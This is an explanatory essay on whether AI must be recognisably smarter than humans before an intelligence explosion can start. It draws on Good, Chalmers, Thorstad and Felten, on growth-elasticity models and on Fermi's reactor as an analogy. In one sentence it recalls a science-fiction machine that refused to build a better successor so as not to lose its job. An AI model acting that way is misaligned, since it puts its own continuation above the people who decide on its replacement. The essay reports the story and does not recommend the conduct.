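# Must machines be recognisably smarter than humans for an intelligence explosion to begin?

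## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in the ability of AI systems, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those do the research faster still. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965, when writing about a machine cleverer than any person. The idea was long discussed mainly in science fiction and philosophy, but in 2026 economists write growth models of it, and AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research their models do. Writers still disagree about whether the process can start before machines are plainly more intelligent than people, partly because "more intelligent" and "start" each have several meanings.

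Two hypothetical laboratories use their machines to design better AI. The first has a single machine that outdoes any person at any intellectual task, but it thinks no faster than a human and its owners cannot copy it. The second runs a hundred thousand copies of one program, and each copy does the work of a competent AI researcher.

The lone genius may change very little. The leading AI companies already employ thousands of researchers, so its ideas have to be worth a good deal compared with the output of all those people to speed up progress noticeably. It also has to wait for experiments, and a large training run can take three months or more. The hundred thousand copies will duplicate one another's work, and if the next advance needs an idea beyond a competent researcher, more copies may not supply it. But suppose they find a way to run twice as many copies on the same computers. The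 laboratory now has two hundred thousand researchers, none cleverer than before. If these find the next doubling sooner than the first hundred thousand found the last one, a runaway process may have started.

The second laboratory is fairly plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by 22 authors from universities, institutes and AI companies, estimated how large an automated workforce one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models have used about half a million tokens on research tasks allotted one human working day. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than present ones. If it needed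 a hundred times more, the same computers would still support the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

### Smarter, and seen to be smarter

The machine in the first laboratory is more intelligent than people in the fullest sense, because it is better at all intellectual work. But a machine could be better than people at AI research and still be mediocre at law, physics or running a shop. Forecasters already treat these as separate milestones. For example, the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks.

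Skill at AI research may be enough to start a feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) split AI capability into a narrow part, useful for improving algorithms, and a broad part, useful in the wider economy. Their condition for acceleration depends only on the narrow part. They find acceleration in the narrow part alone plausible because a computer can easily check whether an algorithm has become faster, and computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They also concede that the split is a strong simplification. A system that is good only at optimisation might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, and the gain would then spread to everything else.

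The hundred thousand copies provide more research labour without being more intelligent than people in any ordinary sense. Research labour is the amount of useful research work done, and it rises with numbers and speed as well as skill. Low cost also matters, because it lets a laboratory afford more copies. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence for a similar reason. A program run ten times faster does ten days' work in one, but its answers in an untimed exam stay the same. Enough extra labour may produce a cleverer machine, but the title question is about what must be in place at the start, and an explosion that ends far above human ability need not begin there.

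A machine could be smarter than people without anyone outside its laboratory knowing. A machine is *recognisably* more intelligent than people if it is clearly better across intellectual work and an outside observer could establish this by testing it. Testing requires access, and Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so research could be substantially automated out of public view. The test results may also be too mixed to settle the question. GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, while other AI systems have produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research.

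The second laboratory is harder to assess. An examiner who tests one of its copies will correctly report that it is a competent researcher. To learn what the laboratory as a whole can do, the examiner would have to count the copies and track how quickly their number grows. Conversely, every expert could agree that the lone machine surpasses people while AI progress continues at its usual pace.

### When the process has begun

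The word "begin" causes as much trouble, largely because people use the same terms for quite different events. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, on work ranging from models that revise their own answers to systems that conduct AI research, and found the same family of "self-" terms applied to very different ambitions. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) reports that "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" are among the few terms that many authors share, and that most others are used only by the author who coined them.

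Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. In its broad sense, it means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. People may take part throughout, and the pace need not rise. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that assesses risk from frontier AI, noted that some writers apply the term to any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth with no human involvement (METR, 2026). The researchers avoid it as a technical term for that reason.

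If an intelligence explosion begins when AI first helps to improve AI, then it began long ago, with machines inferior to people at almost everything, and the answer to the title question is no. But this standard is too broad, because nearly every technology contributes to its own development. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls this pattern "weak recursion" and gives two examples: smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Neither led to a runaway process like an intelligence explosion.

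On a more demanding view, an intelligence explosion begins when AI does most of the improving. Anthropic reported that its AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, so the company has passed that point if one counts lines of code. It has not if one counts work that AI does largely on its own, because it reported that in August its systems completed only 26 per cent of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter standard, defining recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", a stage the company says it has not reached. Ball's "strong recursion" is much the same thing.

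Even full automation of AI research, which is a high bar, requires only that AI systems can do every task in AI research as well as human researchers, not better. Cunningham and colleagues add a condition about price in their definition of "R&D automatability", under which AI must match human researchers at equal cost. They also separate the ability from its use, since a company could keep its human staff after machines had become able to replace them, either because of regulation or because it was slow to change.

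The strictest of these meanings is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up although outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. If a company's models improve twice as fast after it triples its stock of computers, the extra computers alone may explain the speed-up. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, a wholly automated laboratory can slow down year after year. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, who thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

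### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

Whether progress slows or accelerates depends on what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If one per cent more cooks produce half a per cent more meals, the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is 0.5.

In AI research, the quantity that accumulates is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability takes half as much computing power to train. The elasticity that matters is the percentage by which the efficiency that human and artificial researchers add each month rises when the level of efficiency rises by one per cent. If the monthly addition also rises by one per cent, the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If the addition rises by less, the growth rate falls, and if it rises by more, the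 growth rate climbs even without additional people or computers.

If *A* is efficiency and *e* is the elasticity, the monthly addition to efficiency is proportional to *A*ᵉ, and each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵉ times as long as the one before. The table shows three imaginary AI programmes. Each takes 4.5 months for its first doubling, roughly the time software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

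| Elasticity | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Months for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (slowing) | 4.5, 6.4, 9.0, 12.7, 18.0 | about 235 |
| 1 (steady exponential) | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | about 40 |
| 1.39 (accelerating) | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | about 17 |

Nine doublings multiply efficiency by 512. The slowing programme takes almost twenty years to complete them and the accelerating one takes less than a year and a half, although nobody could have told the two apart during the first doubling.

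The accelerating row is based on an estimate by Chan and colleagues for AI research after full automation, and it leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also illustrates the difference between two definitions of an intelligence explosion published in 2026. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration, caused by AI, that packs years of advances into months or less. The programme in the accelerating row meets that definition after about 17 months, when progress runs at more than ten times its original pace and a year's worth takes about five weeks. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. In the accelerating row, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, so even an endless series of doublings would be over in about 19 months.

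No real process meets the strict definition of an intelligence explosion, which describes a property of certain equations. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own formula, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. The looser definition describes something that could happen, but those who proposed it admit that they have no precise way to mark when an explosion begins.

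The two definitions also differ in less obvious cases. If AI systems drove four years' worth of progress in four months and then ran out of things to improve, Cunningham and colleagues would call this a growth spurt, while for Chan and colleagues it could count as an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because some parts of the work have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its efficiency. With an elasticity of 1.01, efficiency still reaches infinity in theory, but only after about 54 years, and progress takes nearly five decades to reach ten times its starting pace. Chan and colleagues note that self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for an explosion in the looser sense, and this example shows that it is not sufficient.

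In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, the elasticity has two sources. First, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, regardless of who does the research. Second, higher efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up research. The size of this second effect is the product of the elasticities at each step. In an invented example, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent, so the effect through AI is 0.6. If past discoveries contribute another 0.2, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. If the 0.3 were 0.5 instead, the total would be 1.2.

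A one per cent gain in AI efficiency improves AI's own research work, which eventually produces a further gain of *k* per cent, where *k* is called the loop strength. If *k* is above 1, the process accelerates on its own. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively judge that AI companies have not yet reached that point.

This condition does not directly depend on whether AI has reached human-level intelligence. It depends on how much small gains in ability affect research, so a weak system could meet it and a superhuman one might not. Ability still matters indirectly, because elasticities change as systems improve. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Anyone who thinks an explosion requires machines smarter than people must therefore explain why AI's effect on research would stay too weak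 until then. One possible reason is research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If AI agents could do everything else but relied on people for this judgement, even a hundred thousand copies would spend much of their time waiting for instructions.

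## I. J. Good's 1965 argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, derived the intelligence explosion from a machine far cleverer than any person, and readers sometimes take him to mean that nothing less would do. He did not claim that. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and drew his conclusion in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

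1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. That machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
6. Its successor can do the same, and so can the successor's successor, which produces an intelligence explosion.

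Good's argument depends on an unstated premise, that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers (2010) added it when he reconstructed the argument in *The Singularity*. If a lesser machine had designed the first ultraintelligent one unaided, machines would already have been producing better machines at a lower level of ability. A team of people and machines might also have designed it. Good expected such "symbiotic" teams to do the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. But his definition compares the machine with one man at a time, so it does not strictly follow that the machine could outdo the team that built it. This gap in the argument is small for a team of one person and one computer, because the new machine could take the person's place, but it is larger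 for a company with thousands of researchers.

At most, then, the argument shows that great superiority is enough for an explosion, and something less might be enough too. The argument also uses only one of the machine's many abilities, skill at designing machines. Good's definition covers poetry and military strategy as well, but his argument doesn't need them.

Good plausibly assumed a machine that surpasses every human because this rules out an objection. If he had started from a machine only as clever as the world's second-best machine designer, a sceptic could have replied that the next improvement needs the very best designer, and Good would have had to argue about how hard that improvement is.

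Good also had an economic reason to disregard machines of ordinary ability. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at twice the cost. If so, developers would soon move beyond human-level machines, so it would hardly matter whether those machines could start an explosion.

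This reasoning depends on the prices Good imagined. He thought simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and a second brain would presumably have needed as much hardware again. A modern AI program costs almost nothing to copy, although running the copies is expensive. If Chan and colleagues are even roughly right that one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, a machine of ordinary research ability is very valuable. Machines might then stay at about that level for some time while doing much of the work of AI research.

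Good had described a less demanding condition three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this last machine, teach it how its own parts fitted together, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". Newton was human, so this explosion starts from roughly the level of the best human scientists. Good defined it as development far faster than any science had seen before, which is closer to the looser modern definition of an intelligence explosion than to runaway growth without limit. Still, he wrote "unquestionably" in both 1962 and 1965, which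 suggests that he did not regard the 1965 condition as a minimum.

In the same essay he considered how he might be wrong. Machines might be very useful for retrieving information, and might translate languages and write music at great speed, but most of their work might look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. If machine intelligence had such a ceiling, he thought, the main hope for an explosion would lie with specially bred human geniuses. He thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling. He did not ask whether enough fast but uninspired machines might start an explosion by themselves.

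### Weaker starting conditions

Chalmers starts lower than Good did in 1965, with human-level AI, which he defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average person. If people produce it by an *extendible method*, a system more intelligent than the cleverest person should follow "soon after", which for Chalmers means within decades. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a human brain is also not obviously extendible beyond a certain point, because a more faithful simulation is no more intelligent than the original brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible.

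People can do all of this extension work themselves. Human-level AI matters to the argument because it shows that researchers have found a method that can be improved. The human-level system need not do any research. Machines take over the design work only after one has become more intelligent than the cleverest person. The margin can be small, whereas Good's machine had to far surpass everyone. A small margin would also be harder for an outside examiner to confirm.

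Chalmers relies on a *proportionality thesis* to get from this machine to an explosion. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, each machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but even an endless series of machines never gets more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. Good's last step, from better machines to an explosion, therefore needs support beyond his definition.

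The slower series would not count as an explosion for Chalmers in any case. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence, in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. His superintelligence is roughly as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, so his definition requires the process to end far above human intelligence.

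The proportionality thesis is not specific to human-level intelligence. Chalmers points out that the process could in principle start with a system far less intelligent than people, provided it could improve itself or design something significantly more intelligent, which could then do the same. His theoretical example is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody had implemented one, and Chalmers doubted that less intelligent systems would have this ability in practice, since humans are the clearest example of designers able to raise intelligence. That doubt was reasonable in 2010 but is weaker now that AI systems write most of the code at a leading AI company, although writing code for human researchers is still far from carrying out the whole process alone.

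Chalmers also restates the argument without relying on general intelligence. It requires only some capacity that brings a proportionate ability to create systems with more of it, and he suggests programming skill as a candidate. An explosion in programming skill would matter to the rest of the world only if other abilities rose with it, and he regards the strength of that link as an open question.

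Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The trigger is an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design" (quoted in Vinding, *When Machines Improve Machines*). This machine has to be better than people only at designing AI, so it need not be recognisably more intelligent than they are.

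A *seed AI*, a term associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a program that can understand and rewrite its own design. It can start from a still lower level, with less general ability than a person, so long as its early improvements make further ones possible. Yudkowsky's paper on how much a system gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent has a section on the minimal conditions for an explosion. He has also compared the start of an explosion to a nuclear reactor going critical, which depends on how many further reactions each reaction causes.

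Other writers require more of the seed. Loosemore (2011) argues in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that the one absolute prerequisite is a machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is "smart enough to understand its own design". A machine that could only run a household would not qualify, because progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly people could think. In his account, the explosion begins when a well-qualified machine "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". The machine has to compete with the best human researchers but does not have to surpass them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* has a similar starting point, AI systems that can fully automate AI research.

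Loosemore expected other people to notice such a machine, since a large team could hardly keep such a long and difficult project secret. That now looks optimistic, because companies use such systems internally first.

All these arguments concern what a machine could do, but it might not do so. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers takes this kind of obstacle more seriously. He thinks that if no explosion happens, the most likely reason is that people or machines choose not to create more intelligent successors, or stop others from doing so.

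### Chess and the logarithm

In a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten objected to Good's argument that a better designer might produce machines that are only slightly better. His evidence was computer chess. For more than thirty years, available computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' playing strength rose in nearly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess skill. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. If machine design resembles chess, even a huge increase in a designer's intelligence improves its designs only a little.

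Felten expressed this mathematically by supposing that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm. In base 10, the logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3, so each tenfold rise in intelligence adds the same amount to the pace of improvement. The table shows an example in which a machine with 10 units of intelligence gains one unit a year. The units and the starting pace are arbitrary.

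| Intelligence | Units gained per year | Annual growth | Years to the next tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | about 55 |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | about 340 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | about 2,460 |

The yearly gain keeps rising, but it becomes tiny relative to the machine's existing intelligence. Over a long time *T*, intelligence grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which Felten calls "barely more than linear". The elasticity is about 0.43 at 10 units of intelligence and 0.14 at 1,000, whereas steady exponential growth would require an elasticity of 1.

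If machine design follows Felten's formula, neither a human-level machine nor Good's ultraintelligent machine sets off an explosion. The machine with 1,000 units improves three times as fast as the machine with 10, but it still needs more than two thousand years for its next tenfold rise.

Chess is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo points means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He proposes using only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence, but intuitions differ. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid the problem by measuring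 algorithmic efficiency. Chess ratings cannot show how one gain in efficiency affects the next, because chess programs do not design their successors.

Felten thought that nobody could know for sure whether machine design is like chess, but he found it "very plausible" given what he knew of complexity theory (the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources). He concluded that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof. This is fair, and enough to refute Good's "unquestionably".

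### Whether fast growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants more than Felten does. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and he does not dispute that research in a young field can speed up. But he denies that growth would stay fast long enough to make machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

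Fast growth has often given way to slow growth. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad expects AI research to slow too, and compares it to fishing a deep pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s drug companies obtained more than forty US approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, and in the 2000s they obtained fewer than one. Chip makers kept up their regular doublings between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it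 lies in the problems themselves.

Another of his reasons is bottlenecks. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware, for instance, requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and cleverer designs do not speed up all of this work.

Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but replied that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might well lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10 per cent. His example was Alan Turing, whose abilities differed from an average person's by a relatively small amount, but who designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from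 the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. And it is doubtful whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves. Thorstad's argument is stronger, because one early success is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of machines.

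A stronger reply is that returns do not have to hold up forever. Chalmers observes that his thesis need only hold for one type of system, over a limited number of generations. He adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. Loosemore makes a similar point about bottlenecks. Some experiments look unavoidably slow, such as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, but a clever enough experimenter might learn the same thing from smaller and quicker tests. He concedes that nobody can know in advance how often this would work, so his argument gives a reason to doubt that bottlenecks are fatal without showing that they are mild.

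Most of Thorstad's case concerns how far an explosion would go. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". So he could be right even if AI systems set off a short burst of progress that Chan and colleagues would count as an intelligence explosion.

Bottlenecks are a greater problem if the explosion starts with a weaker machine than Good's. A machine that is good only at AI design leaves other intellectual work, such as planning chip factories, to people, and any of that work could hold up the rest. Good's machine could do all of it and would have to wait only for physical processes. A weaker machine is also less certain to make the first improvement. By definition, Good's machine can outdo any single human designer, but a machine that only equals human designers may get stuck where they do, unless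 its speed or numbers make up for it.

Diminishing returns are a greater problem for Good's argument. Before anyone could build a machine far beyond every human being, researchers would have had to make a long series of discoveries, probably including most of the easy ones. A human-level machine would arrive earlier, with more easy discoveries still to make. Felten's formula also gives much higher percentage growth at 10 units than at 1,000. If diminishing returns are the main obstacle, an explosion may be more likely to start near the human level than far above it.

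## The nuclear chain reaction as a model

The number of easy discoveries left in a field depends on the field, not on who works in it. Likewise, the start of an intelligence explosion may depend more on the whole research process than on any one machine. Some writers compare this process to a nuclear chain reaction. A large enough pile of uranium can sustain a reaction, even though its atoms are the same as those in a smaller pile.

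Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles when he returned to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On this view, an idea put into a machine has some effect and then dies away, like a neutron that enters a pile below its critical size. In a large enough pile, Turing wrote, the disturbance from the neutron would very likely keep growing until it destroyed the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals seemed to him clearly subcritical, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

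Turing's threshold falls within the human range, so a machine could pass it without being cleverer than the cleverest people. But Turing was writing about ideas in general, not about machines that design better machines. He also did not claim that the comparison proved anything, and called it and a neighbouring analogy "recitations tending to produce belief".

Yudkowsky (2008) compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that such an AI could improve in one sudden, very large jump once it passed a critical threshold. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built at the University of Chicago in 1942. He told the story at greater length in a 2008 essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

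### Fermi's reactor

The reactor was a stack of graphite containing lumps of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases a little over two neutrons on average. Each of these may split another atom, but many leak out of the pile or are absorbed by material that does not split. According to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), these losses determine whether each generation of neutrons is larger or smaller than the last. Physicists call the average number of further fissions that each fission causes the effective multiplication factor, and they too write it as *k*. Each layer Fermi's team added made the pile bigger, so a smaller proportion of the neutrons escaped and *k* rose. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept *k* down while the team worked.

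Each generation of neutrons is larger than the one before if *k* is above 1, and smaller if *k* is below 1, in which case a disturbance dies out. Suppose one pile has a *k* of 0.9994 and another has a *k* of 1.0006, and each starts with 1,000 neutrons and receives no more from outside. After one generation the averages are 999.4 and 1,000.6, a difference too small to detect. After 10,000 generations the first pile has two or three neutrons left and the second has about 400,000. A neutron in the second pile is very slightly more likely to hit an atom before it escapes, but it moves at the same speed and splits atoms in the same way as a neutron in the first.

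Yudkowsky gives the multiplication factor *k* of the first reaction as 1.0006 and says its intensity doubled every two minutes during the 28 minutes Fermi let it run. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) also put *k* at about 1.0006 with 57 layers in place and all the cadmium removed, but he reported that the intensity doubled about every minute under those conditions. He also mentioned a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, but this is the time in which the intensity grows by a factor of about 2.7, so it corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 minutes. Someone may later have confused the two quantities, or the last control rod may still have been partly inside the pile during the first run, in which case *k* was a little below 1.0006.

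The two-minute doubling time still appears in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It implies 14 doublings, which would have multiplied the intensity about 16,000 times, whereas 28 doublings would have multiplied it more than 250 million times. Yudkowsky's argument holds in either case because it requires only that *k* was just above 1.

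Fermi's report also shows that crossing the threshold need not be dramatic. He observed that when *k* is just below 1, the intensity takes a long time to level off, and that when *k* is just above 1, it rises rather slowly. With a control rod one centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. On the day of the first run, the team saw the readings climb and level off several times. Before the decisive withdrawal of the rod, Fermi announced that this time they would not level off, which anyone without his calculations could have learned only by waiting.

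The reaction grew slowly because a small share of neutrons emerge late, which lengthens the generation time, the time each trip round the loop takes. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a margin of about 0.65 per cent separates a controllable reaction from one that no longer depends on these late neutrons. In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) argues that certain delays similarly keep AI self-improvement slow enough for human institutions to govern, but he thinks those delays are eroding.

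### Gains that cause further gains

Loop strength, *k*, corresponds in AI research to the multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and people find a way to make a company's AI systems 1 per cent more efficient. The improved systems do more research, which eventually adds another 0.5 per cent. That gain leads to a further 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total gain, in per cent, is *S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …. Everything after the initial 1 is *k* times the whole total, so *S* = 1 + *kS*. For any *k* below 1, this gives *S* = 1/(1 − *k*).

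An initial gain of 1 per cent therefore grows to 2 per cent if *k* is 0.5, and to 10 per cent if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table adds the percentages, and compounding them would make the larger totals somewhat higher.

| *k* | Gain after 1 round (%) | After 5 rounds (%) | After 20 rounds (%) | Eventual gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
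| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 21 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 64 | no limit |

After one round, the loops with a *k* of 0.9 and 1.1 have produced almost the same gain. If a round takes six months, a large difference would take years to appear, even with perfect measurements.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose the company's human researchers make its systems 1 per cent more efficient every month. Without help from AI, efficiency doubles in nearly six years. With a *k* of 0.9, the pace eventually settles at about 10 per cent a month, and efficiency doubles in about seven months. But if the researchers stopped work, progress would gradually die out. If *k* rose from 0.5 to 0.9 over a few years, progress would become five times faster without becoming self-sustaining. A sharp speed-up is therefore weak evidence that AI research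 has passed the threshold.

Fermi's pile behaved in the same way before it went critical. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and these served as the steady outside input. Between the 15th layer and the 54th, the neutron intensity at the centre rose almost 300-fold. Some of this rise came from the pile's greater size alone. By Fermi's formula, the intensity would have risen about sevenfold in a pile of the same dimensions whose material only just replaced the neutrons it absorbed. That leaves a further factor of about forty, which was gained while the pile was still below the threshold.

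Fermi also used these measurements to estimate the threshold. He divided the figure for size by the intensity and plotted the result against the number of layers. The line fell steadily and, if extended, would reach zero at about the 56th layer, where the intensity would in theory become infinite. An AI company could try something similar. If its systems' help eventually multiplies the pace of progress by *M*, while people and computers stay fixed, then *k* is 1 − 1/*M*. Doubling the pace implies a *k* of 0.5, and quadrupling it implies 0.75. But *M* is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without AI.

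A feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to cause an explosion, which also weakens the case that an explosion is already under way. Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, argues that Good's ultraintelligent machine is unnecessary, because an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. People and their machines already form such a system, he says, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers. He is right that the loop exists and that no single machine has to complete it. But this shows only that *k* is above zero, as it was in Fermi's pile, where fissions were causing other fissions weeks before the pile went critical.

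### Why the machine need not look different

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team took the pile past the threshold by pulling a cadmium-covered strip of wood another twelve inches out of it. The uranium had not changed since that morning. AI research could cross its own threshold through an equally unremarkable step.

Two companies could use identical AI systems as researchers and still have different values of *k*. In the first, the systems wait days for their experiments to run, so making them more capable adds little to the pace of discovery, and *k* is 0.8. The second has plenty of spare computing power, and its *k* is 1.05. Testing the systems would not reveal this difference, because it lies in the companies. The first company might raise its *k* above 1 without making its systems any more intelligent, either by buying computers or by dropping a rule that a person must approve each experiment.

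As with the elasticity of 1.01, barely passing the threshold would not produce a noticeable explosion. If each round takes six months and *k* stays at 1.05, an initial gain of 1 per cent grows to only about 2.7 per cent in the twentieth round, ten years later. With a *k* of 2, the gain would exceed 30 per cent in the fifth round. Yudkowsky's sudden jump therefore requires either a *k* well above 1 or very short rounds.

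### Where research differs from uranium

Yudkowsky calls his own analogy "inexact" because discoveries, unlike neutrons, are not interchangeable. A programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, so each gain needs a new idea. Yudkowsky suggests viewing the process broadly enough to ignore the differences between individual discoveries, and asking how many further improvements each one triggers on average.

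That average may fall as the work goes on. Suppose *k* starts at 1.2, above the threshold, and drops by 5 per cent with each round because the remaining problems are harder. A first gain of 1 per cent leads to gains of 1.2, 1.37, 1.48 and 1.52 per cent, after which the gains shrink. The total is about 14 per cent, roughly what a loop with a constant *k* of 0.93, below the threshold, would have produced. So the initial value of *k* is a poor guide to how far the process will go.

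There is some reason to expect this pattern. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson objected that when tools improve one another, the burst of improvement usually runs out quickly. The writer Ramez Naam made a similar point in 2010, in a passage quoted by Vinding. He regarded large companies as superintelligences that already improve themselves, and noted that Google's revenue, workforce and number of servers were all growing more slowly in percentage terms than before. The comparison is loose, because a company's revenue depends on its customers as well as on its ability to improve itself. But it shows that something can keep improving itself while its growth slows, which the formula for *k* also allows.

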